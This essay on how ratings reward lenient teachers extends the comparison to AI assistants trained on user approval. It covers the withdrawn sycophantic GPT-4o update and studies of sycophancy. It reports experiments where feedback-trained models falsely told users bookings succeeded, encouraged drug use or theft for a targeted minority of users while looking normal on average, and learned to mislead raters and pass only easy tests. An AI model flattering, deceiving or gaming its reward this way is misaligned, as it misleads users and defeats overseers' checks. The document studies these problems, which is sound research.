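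The negative β supports the view that these teachers were lenient. If the extra marks had come from coursework that taught something the exam missed, their students should have done better later. Insler and colleagues suggest that easy grades give students the wrong idea of how hard a subject is and how much they need to study. They found more harm among women and extroverts, who they think may respond more to such grades.

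They also cite the larger effect outside science, because a politics course builds much less on a history course than second-semester calculus does on first-semester calculus. But history and politics teachers set and mark their own final exams, so E is not independent of their grading. The correlation between the two teacher effects was 0.85 in those subjects, compared with 0.41 in science and maths, so the effects are much harder to tell apart.

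### Why the harm is probably smaller

Another problem is that the controls include both the student's general ability and their grade in the first course, which the lenient teacher helped to set.

Suppose leniency does no harm, and a lenient teacher gives a B for work that a strict teacher would mark as a C+. Two students enter the next course with a B, one from each teacher. The strict teacher's student knows more and will probably do better. Comparing students with the same earlier grade therefore makes leniency look harmful even when it isn't.

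Because the academy assigns students almost at random, a fair comparison doesn't need that control. Without the controls, β in science and maths is only −0.019, about 2% of a standard deviation. The estimate is still more than three times its standard error. However, Insler and colleagues' standard errors account for the same student appearing several times, but not for classmates sharing a teacher, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They added both controls at once, so their results don't show how much of the change from −0.019 to −0.058 came from each.

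The same difficulty affects Insler and colleagues' results for students who took three calculus courses in a row. A lenient teacher in the second course appeared to lower grades in the third by 0.15 points, and a lenient teacher in the first course by 0.08. They conclude that the harm fades. But if the earlier grade they held fixed came from the second course, that choice alone would make the second teacher's leniency look more harmful.

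### Do exam gains last?

The positive α appears to conflict with the Air Force study, in which teachers who raised calculus scores seemed, if anything, to lower their students' later scores. Many readers, including Butcher and colleagues, took the Air Force result as a sign of teaching to the test. Insler and colleagues, however, conclude that the exam gains in their own study reflected real learning.

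The disagreement is smaller than it seems. Carrell and West's direct estimate is so uncertain that a teacher one standard deviation better at raising calculus scores could have changed later scores by anywhere from about −0.10 to +0.08 standard deviations. When Insler and colleagues used the exam effect without the course-grade effect, they found a change of 0.017 grade points, or about +0.02 standard deviations, which is well within Carrell and West's range.

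The Naval Academy study also had more data and looked at the next course in a sequence, as did the Phoenix study, which found that exam gains lasted. Good exam results seem more likely to help a little in the next course than to do harm, at least when other people write and mark the exam.

### Popular teachers and difficult ones

Insler and colleagues used scores from Rate My Professors, a public website where students rate teachers for overall quality and difficulty, because they did not have the academy's own teaching evaluations. The two scores had a correlation of −0.6, so students generally gave higher quality scores to teachers they found easier.

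Students whose teachers had higher overall scores tended to get lower grades in the next course (a coefficient of −0.020). When Insler and colleagues compared teachers whom students had found equally difficult, the coefficient became +0.019. Greater difficulty went with higher grades in the next course, and its coefficient was about four times as large, at +0.078. An overall score seems to combine a useful judgement of the teaching with a penalty for being demanding, and the penalty is large enough to hide the judgement.

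Students of teachers in both the most popular and least popular quarters did worse later than students of middling teachers. Grades in the next course were about 0.12 points lower for students of popular, easy teachers and 0.16 points lower for students of unpopular, easy teachers, so students did recognise some of the bad teaching. Students of unpopular, difficult teachers did best, with later grades about 0.05 points higher. Just under 2% of teachers were both popular and difficult, and the study found no clear effect for them.

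These estimates also hold the student's earlier grade fixed. If students call a strict grader difficult, that control will exaggerate the benefit of difficulty, just as it exaggerates the harm of leniency. But the reversal remained when Insler and colleagues included both grading measures, which makes it more credible.

The website is a poor substitute for an official questionnaire in some ways. Only 321 of the 686 teachers had a profile. Those profiles averaged 13 ratings, and some had just one. Students who post may have unusually strong opinions, and some may post after taking the next course, when they know how well the teacher prepared them. At other universities, though, website scores have correlated with official ratings at above 0.6. The website also includes a direct question about difficulty, which most official forms lack.

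### When effort alone lowers ratings

Students could dislike a difficult teacher because of the low grades or the work. A Harvard experiment separated these explanations. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (2019), Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught some physics students through a polished lecture and had others work on problems in small groups. Both groups covered the same material, then swapped methods for a second topic.

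Tests at the end of each session showed that students learned more from the problem-solving classes, but the students felt they had learned less. Deslauriers and colleagues attribute this largely to the extra mental effort, which students took as a sign that they were learning badly. Lenient grading can't explain the result, because the students were judging single class sessions rather than a teacher who had given them easy grades.

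Students took the test straight after the class, so it is weak evidence of what they remembered months later. They also rated their own learning, which is only part of what a teaching evaluation covers. Even so, the experiment shows that students could rate the less effective method higher at a university where every teacher graded identically. It also fits Braga and colleagues' explanation of the Bocconi results, that students mark down teachers who make them work.

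### Lenient grading in schools

Easy grades may also do harm by giving students less reason to work. In autumn 2014 Wellesley began giving first-semester students only a pass or fail, while their teachers continued to record letter grades. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2024), in *Making the (Letter) Grade*, found that the recorded grades fell by 0.13 points, or 23% of a standard deviation. After considering whether students had moved to stricter science courses or teachers had become worse, they concluded that the drop was consistent with students working less. Pass/fail grading is an extreme case, since students gain nothing on their transcript by doing better than a pass, while a lenient grader still leaves some reward for good work.

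The longest follow-up comes from American high schools. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) used records from Los Angeles and Maryland, and linked the Maryland records to college and earnings data. They measured leniency by how much higher a teacher's grades were than students' standardised test scores and other characteristics would predict. Students whose maths and English teachers were on average one standard deviation more lenient had test scores about 0.02 standard deviations lower the next year. These students were also less likely to finish high school, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland.

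In Maryland, students of more lenient teachers were also less likely to go to college and earned less up to six years after they were due to leave school. Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient reduces the combined lifetime earnings of all the students they teach in a year by $213,872. They project this figure over whole careers from earnings data that end when the students are in their twenties.

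Passing students who should have failed can keep some of them in school, even if undeserved A's may only give students less reason to study. Some teachers were especially reluctant to fail students, whatever they did with the higher grades. Having a teacher one standard deviation higher on this measure lowered students' chance of repeating a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland, and raised their chance of finishing high school by 0.2 to 0.5 points. This leniency had no effect on later test scores. Its benefits went mainly to weaker students, for whom one failed course could mean not graduating.

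These pupils weren't randomly assigned to teachers, so the results depend on how well Denning and colleagues adjusted for differences between pupils. Lenient teachers also tended to be worse at raising test scores, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of their grading. But the harm appears in two school systems and in outcomes, such as earnings, that later teachers don't grade. The study has no student ratings, so it can't show whether pupils preferred the lenient teachers.

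### Do ratings make teachers more lenient?

In *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, Stroebe (2020) argues that ratings encourage leniency because universities use them to decide promotions and pay. His argument requires only that teachers believe lenient grading will improve their ratings, since that belief gives them a reason to grade leniently even if it is wrong. He describes the result as a kind of exchange between students who need good grades and teachers who need good ratings.

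Many teachers believe that lenient grading raises their ratings. In a survey of 208 faculty at California State University, Fullerton, about 65% thought that raising their grading standards would lower their ratings. At the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse, 38% of survey respondents said they had made their courses easier after the university introduced ratings, and 22% said they had cut material. But 40% also said that ratings had led them to state their course's aims more clearly, and 32% said they had been led to provide more handouts and similar aids.

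Students' course choices add to the pressure to grade leniently. Cornell University began publishing the median grade for each course in 1998. The share of enrolments in courses with a median of A then rose from 23.5% to 33.4%, and students with lower test scores accounted for most of the rise. A strict teacher may therefore get fewer students as well as lower ratings. At Wellesley, the departments that had to lower their grades lost about 30% of their majors.

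Stroebe also points to the long rise in American grades while students' weekly time in class and studying fell from 40 hours in 1961 to 27 in 2003. The timing only partly fits the idea that ratings caused the rise. Grades rose again from the 1980s as ratings became standard practice. But they had already risen steeply in the 1960s, and only 29% of colleges collected ratings in 1973, so something else must have caused much of the earlier rise.

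Defenders of ratings say that students know things about a teacher that nobody else does. Shortly before Stroebe's first article, Benton and Ryalls (2016) wrote *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction* for the IDEA Center, which publishes research and advice on student ratings. They point out that students repeatedly see what happens in class, and recommend using ratings as one of many sources. This is a good reason not to abolish ratings, but a weaker answer to the incentive problem, because a teacher may grade leniently even if ratings are only one part of a case for promotion.

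Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, advise readers to ask whether a study critical of student ratings supports its causal conclusion and whether its result applies elsewhere. The Wellesley study supports its causal conclusion well, but one selective women's college is a narrow basis for a general rule. Stroebe's surveys are weak on both counts because they relied on small groups of volunteers reporting what they believed or remembered doing. The surveys show that the incentive exists, but not how much of the rise in grades it caused.

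### How much would correcting for grades fix?

It is reasonable to conclude that softer grading raises ratings and probably makes students do slightly worse later on. But no study has measured how much of the gap between ratings and later learning comes from leniency. A university that blames leniency for the whole gap might expect to close it by adjusting ratings for grades.

Greenwald and Gillmore proposed adjusting course ratings for lenient grading, and the University of Washington corrects its ratings for how the grades students expect in a course compare with their usual grades. When Greenwald and Gillmore adjusted the ratings of 254 courses for grading and class size, about 10% of the courses moved up or down the ranking by more than 30 percentage points. They preferred adjusting ratings to abandoning them, partly because they thought it useful to know how much students like a course.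 They compared a course's appeal to a doctor's bedside manner, which may not cure anyone but can affect whether patients follow the treatment and come back.

Correcting ratings for expected grades would take some credit away from teachers who get excellent work out of a class, because students may expect high grades when they have been taught well. Greenwald and Gillmore also wanted questionnaires to cover workload, which a correction for grades alone would miss. At the Air Force Academy there would have been no leniency to correct for, but the ratings would still have been a poor guide to later results.

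## Do people also give higher ratings to AI answers that please them?

An AI assistant can please its users by agreeing with them when they are wrong, much as a teacher can please students by grading leniently. In experiments, people rate such answers higher. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT because it agreed with users too readily. The company had trained that version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

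### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

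In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

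Changes that look harmless on their own can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 points above a flattering one. The new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings then adds 0.2 points to the flattering answer, and another change adds 0.2 more. Either change alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but together they put the flattering one ahead by 0.1.

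OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, personality and similar topics. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users liked the model, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

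The trial with users was unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied on the same kind of judgement as the training. A university would make the same mistake if it tested whether its ratings rewarded lenient teachers by asking another class to rate the same teachers.

It is less certain that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its accounts includes the weights it used or the results of removing one change at a time.

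### How Claude's users rated risky conversations

OpenAI didn't publish figures for how users rated flattering answers. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They had another AI model look for signs that Claude might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might agree that a user's relatives and the government were conspiring against them, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sent during a break-up.

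The AI grader rated each conversation on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In tests, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of a person's grade. That is a fairly loose standard with only four levels, so the results are better for comparing large groups than for judging single conversations.

Conversations with moderate or severe signs of risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds of distortion and was similar across topics. Severe cases were rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Claude risked severely distorting the user's beliefs in about 1 in 1,300. But about 8% of the conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind.

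One reason for the high ratings is that users had usually asked for the kind of answer they got. Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that people sought these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom pushed back. Someone who asks for a verdict and gets one will often be satisfied. But the study can't show that the risky answers caused the high ratings, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

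Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened. For actions, the user might say they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. For beliefs, the user might say Claude had revealed a conspiracy to them and start cutting off friends.

| What Claude risked distorting | Approval where there was a risk | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
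|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

All the signs in the last column came from the same transcript as the advice, so the column does not show that delayed outcomes overturned the first impression for values and actions. The researchers did not contact users later or link one conversation to the next, so the column would miss a user who sent the message, regretted it and never came back to say so.

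Regret was also one of the signs the grader looked for. Users who say they regret following advice tend to give it a thumbs-down, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers chose these conversations. Users who took similar advice and were happy with the result would mostly be missing, so the comparison can't show how often advice that pleases people at first turns out badly.

The result for beliefs is more troubling because it doesn't have this problem. People who have adopted a false belief don't know it is false, so they have no reason to withdraw their approval. If asked again a month later, they might give the same thumbs-up. Someone would have to check the belief against the facts to find the error.

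### Does a reward model share the users' taste?

A company that trains on other judgements as well as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may end up with a reward model that prefers different answers than its users do. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard reward model, trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had an AI model invent 3,600 conversations in which the last message invited a distorting answer, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the reward model chose the best.

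The share of distorting answers barely changed between picking an answer at random and picking the one the reward model scored highest out of 32. If the model tended to score distorting answers higher, their share would have risen as it chose from larger groups, which are more likely to contain a high-scoring one, and if it tended to score them lower, their share would have fallen. The researchers confirmed that the share could have moved either way by testing one selector that chose a distorting answer whenever it could and another that always avoided them.

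The standard reward model therefore neither favoured nor discouraged these answers, even though users' ratings favoured them. This is reassuring about one way of training, and a reason not to assume that every assistant learns to give the answers its users like. But the prompts were artificial, and the AI grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference. Choosing the best of 32 answers also usually applies much less pressure than a full training run, so the test might have missed a slight preference that training would magnify.

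### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Claude's users chose what to discuss, and people who want their suspicions confirmed may give higher ratings whatever the answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by randomly choosing who got an agreeable answer.

They first measured how often 11 AI models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts where other members had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes a post from someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the poster's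 intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park for not providing bins.

The models included GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, which are now old. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, so current assistants may take the user's side less often. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with people are less likely to become outdated, because they concern how users react when an assistant agrees with them.

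The three experiments had 2,405 American participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum in which most members had blamed the person who posted. Each then read a reply that either approved of what they had done or said they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up either to approve or to disapprove.

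Afterwards participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the difference in points between those who got approval and those who got criticism.

| What participants reported | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
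| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. The analysis was exploratory, but writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating on a scale.

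In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether the reply had a warm, human tone. In the second, they told some participants that a person had written it. Neither change significantly affected how much the reply changed people's views of the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much, so a label saying "written by AI" would probably not protect users from this kind of flattery. Many described the agreeable AI as fair or objective, although its replies were less likely to mention the other person's side.

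The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to take attempts at one as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference came from liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism. This matters less for training than it might seem, because a reward model is trained only on how two answers compare.

It is also harder to say whether approval did harm in the third experiment. The forum's members had already decided who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but the researchers heard only the participant's side of the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers took all the measurements straight after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the people in conflict later made up.

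### Training on approval

These studies show what users like, but not how training on their ratings changes a model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

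In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly to hearing about an error. After training, the model often said the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York. In another scenario, people in something like a therapy session want to take drugs or steal, and give a thumbs-up when the assistant encourages them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

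It is unlikely that everyone in therapy would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the second scenario with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to encourage those users and continued to give the rest sensible advice. At first, the users' descriptions hinted that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the assistant, but the result held when the model wasn't told that they were gullible. Anyone who checked the model's average behaviour would have seen little wrong. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and offensive language were no different from the original model's.

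Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in examples of safe behaviour did little, even when these made up 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but sometimes it led to a different harmful behaviour. In the booking scenario, the trained model stopped falsely reporting successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

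The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed to reward bad answers. It therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions from real users, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, and the result was a much milder fault, needless goodbyes.

Williams and colleagues also explain why users' ratings may be easier to game than those of paid raters. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. But users reveal a good deal about themselves as they talk, so the model can learn to treat different people differently.

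### Can training teach a model to mislead paid raters?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested paid raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks judged the answers, and 10 students who could program judged the code. The raters had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

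After the models were trained, the judges approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of their answers about stories and 14 points more of their programs, but the models were hardly any more accurate. Wrong answers about stories fooled the judges 41% to 47% of the time before training and 65% to 70% afterwards, depending on which of two reward models the researchers used. For faulty programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%.

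Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code behind this result, which had for a while looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on human judgements teaches models to mislead people. Carroll had co-led the study with simulated users, so he was unlikely to dismiss the danger.

The code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the trained model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the story. Under these conditions, the trained model could do little better than guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same one of the two answers about 98%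 of the time.

They then reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model, giving it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the text. They did not repeat the part with human judges, rerun the other story experiment or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

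The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about what normal training does. But its human judges did make the mistakes that Wen and colleagues recorded, even though they had the story in front of them. It is still reasonable to conclude that people given three minutes often accept a well-argued wrong answer, and that a model will learn to produce such answers if nothing in its training rewards the right ones. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has already caused this kind of problem in real products.

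### How far the comparison with teaching holds

An AI's agreement with users resembles lenient grading in the most important respect, since both raise ratings when researchers vary them on purpose. The experiments on quarrels also measured a possible harm, which the Wellesley study of grades did not. People who rated the agreeable answers higher also became less willing to put things right.

Unlike a lenient grade, agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. A company could lower the reward for every answer that agrees with the user, much as the University of Washington adjusts ratings for expected grades, but this would also penalise the assistant for agreeing with users who are right. To avoid this, the company would have to know which users are wrong, which is feasible for arithmetic but much harder for a quarrel between friends.

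Students also give lower ratings to teachers who make them work, and an assistant can save its users effort without flattering them. For example, it can write the whole message to an angry sister instead of asking what the user wants to say. But the comparison with teaching holds only for some uses. A teacher who did the students' homework would be failing at the job, but most people who ask an assistant for a letter or a program just want the letter or the program, so saving them effort is helpful. It becomes a problem when the user wanted to learn something or would later wish they had made the decision themselves.

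Users also have an advantage over students because they can often check the result soon. A person can run a program within a minute, while a calculus student may not discover gaps until the following term. But checking makes the rating more accurate only if the user does it before rating. In the booking scenario, the false confirmation received a thumbs-up before the error came to light, and a real traveller would have discovered it at the airport. With advice about a marriage, the user may never get a clear sign of whether it was good.

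*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) points out that if an automatic test supplies the reward and the reward still favours bad answers, the test itself must be faulty. In their programming experiment, for example, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, to imitate the simple checks that people tend to make. The model learned to write programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones.

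The evidence is weaker for AI than for teaching, because the studies of Claude's users and of quarrels had no equivalent of the follow-on course. We have good evidence that pleasing answers get higher ratings, but much less evidence of how often highly rated answers turn out to be bad.

The comparison probably understates the danger when it comes to the strength of the incentive. A teacher who wants better ratings might raise grades a little, but most teachers have standards of their own and colleagues who would notice if everyone got an A. Shapira and colleagues worked out what training does to a small bias in the judges' preferences. In the simplest case, a model can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and every agreeing answer scores δ points more than every correcting one. If p is the share of answers that agreed before training and q is the share afterwards, then

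q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × e^(βδ)

Here β is the strength of the training. It is larger when the company sets a smaller penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose the model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before training, and the gap δ is 0.5. Judges then have a mild preference for the agreeing answer, choosing it in about 62% of comparisons. After training, the model agrees 29% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 4, and 93% if β is 8. The judges' preference is the same in all three cases, so the differences come only from the strength of the training, β.

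By the same formula, the danger is small if judges on average prefer the correcting answer, because δ is then negative and stronger training makes the model agree less. It is also small if the model already almost never agrees with mistaken users, because p is then close to zero and moderate training has little to amplify. But real answers don't come in just two kinds with fixed scores. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make the model agree more, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments.

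They also calculated the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. The penalty wouldn't remove the sycophancy the model started with. A company can apply such a correction to every copy of its assistant at once, and it can undo a mistake quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored the old version of GPT-4o within days. A university that finds its teachers grading too leniently has to persuade them one at a time or impose a rule like Wellesley's.

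## Which later measures of an AI's help exist, and do they contradict first impressions?

AI assistants have no single equivalent of the follow-on course, because people use them for tasks with different later results, such as fixing programs, revising for exams and deciding whether to leave a job. Studies of learning, personal advice and programming have nevertheless measured AI help both at first and later. Sometimes the later results reversed the early ones. More often the benefit shrank, and in a few studies it lasted.

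### What can be observed later

Delayed outcome signals differ in what they observe, and this largely determines how long they take and what they miss.

| What is observed | Usual wait | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second rating, after the user has acted | Minutes for a program, months for a career move | Mistakes the user never discovers |
| Traces of use, such as code kept or a support case reopened | Seconds to months | The reason the user kept or dropped something |
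| A test taken without the AI | Minutes to a school term | Help that wasn't meant to teach anything |
| An event that settles a forecast | Until the event happens or fails to | Advice that makes no checkable prediction |
| The user's later wellbeing | Weeks or longer | Small or specific benefits |

A second rating, given later, is the measure closest to what companies already collect. It should reveal a false report of success, but not an error that the user still believes, as some of Claude's users seemed to. People also seldom know how a task would have gone without the AI. A programmer who finishes a job in three hours with an assistant can only guess whether working alone would have taken two hours or four.

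Usage records can help measure an AI's help without relying on anyone's opinion. GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, counts the characters of suggested code that programmers accept and then keep. It also tracks the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers accept, but that rate alone would favour an assistant that made many short, obvious suggestions. In October 2025 GitHub reported that a new model had raised the number of accepted and retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The number of retained characters isn't a pure measure of lasting value, though, because longer suggestions would raise it even if programmers deleted the same proportion as before.

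An earlier GitHub study raises some doubt about judging AI help by how much of its code is retained. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Albert Ziegler and colleagues checked whether accepted code was still there up to ten minutes later. How often programmers accepted suggestions was a better predictor of how productive they felt than whether the code survived. But feeling productive is itself an impression, so this result doesn't show which measure is more accurate.

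Whether code survives is also an ambiguous measure. A programmer may keep faulty code because nobody has tested it, or delete good code because the plan changed. A customer who reopens a support case probably got a bad answer the first time, but a case can also stay closed because the customer gave up. Return visits to a chatbot are just as hard to interpret.

A test without the AI shows what the user can now do alone, which matters only if they wanted to learn.

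Forecasts have the advantage that the world settles them. If an assistant gives an event a probability p, a common way to score it is

score = (p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance is 70%. An assistant that says 70% will score 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.21. One that says 95%, perhaps because users like a confident answer, will average about 0.27. The boaster still gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is most of the time, so it takes many forecasts to expose the exaggeration. Some warnings also prevent what they predict. If an assistant tells a user that they will run out of money by June and they cut their spending, the forecast will look wrong although it helped.

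Later wellbeing is the measure closest to what people want from advice about their lives. But it also depends on their health, work, family and much else, so the effect of one conversation has to be large to be detected.

### Where later measures reversed the verdict

The clearest reversal comes from school maths. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot similar to ChatGPT, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. On the practice problems, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% higher. But on a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than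 those who had practised without AI, which is about 50 marks where the others would have got 60.

The chat logs may explain the gap between practice and exam scores. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with the plain chatbot simply asked it for the answer, and it was right only 51% of the time. A current model would make far fewer mistakes, which would raise practice scores further. But it wouldn't by itself make students do the thinking, so the gap could even widen.

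Bastani and colleagues' early measure was a practice score, not a rating. But students would base a rating on that kind of evidence, and a student who had just solved more problems than usual would have had good reason to be pleased. Taking the tool away exposed the problem, and that can be done without a long wait.

In one study of programming, measured completion times contradicted programmers' impressions of how much AI had helped. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. Whether they could use AI was decided at random for each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer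 with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The programmers made the 20% estimate after they had done the work, so it was in effect a second rating, and it was nearly as wrong as the forecast. This is a serious weakness in second ratings. Waiting helps people who later learn how things turned out, but these programmers never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI.

That study used tools from early 2025, and METR's later work suggests that AI now saves programmers time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first study now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

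Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, but they probably understate its benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Others declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put some of them off. The programmers are therefore probably right by now that AI makes them faster, but their sense of how much remains doubtful.

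The gains people report from AI have grown a great deal. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. When respondents estimated the change in the value of their work instead of its speed, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to inspect the work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

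METR's newest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, doesn't rely on self-reports or let programmers choose their own tasks. METR gave all participants eight hours of active work to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose), and randomly assigned them to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users matched the Opus 4.6 users' eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since both groups had AI, the pilot can't show how much faster either was than people working without it. It does show that researchers can rank two assistants by results within a working day, without asking users which one felt better.

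In open-source software, where volunteers propose changes and a project's maintainers review them, one early effect of an AI reviewer also reversed over time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer with projects that didn't. Human contributors proposed more changes just after the tool arrived, but later they proposed fewer than contributors to the other projects. Meanwhile, maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposals, partly because automated accounts were submitting more of them. A project that judged the tool by its first weeks would have missed the later drop in human proposals. That drop isn't necessarily a loss, because fewer proposals may be worth more if they are more careful.

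### Where the benefit shrank or disappeared

The hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish experiment largely avoided the harm to exam results. But any gain on the exam was far smaller than its 127% gain in practice, so even the better tool looked far more useful during practice than afterwards.

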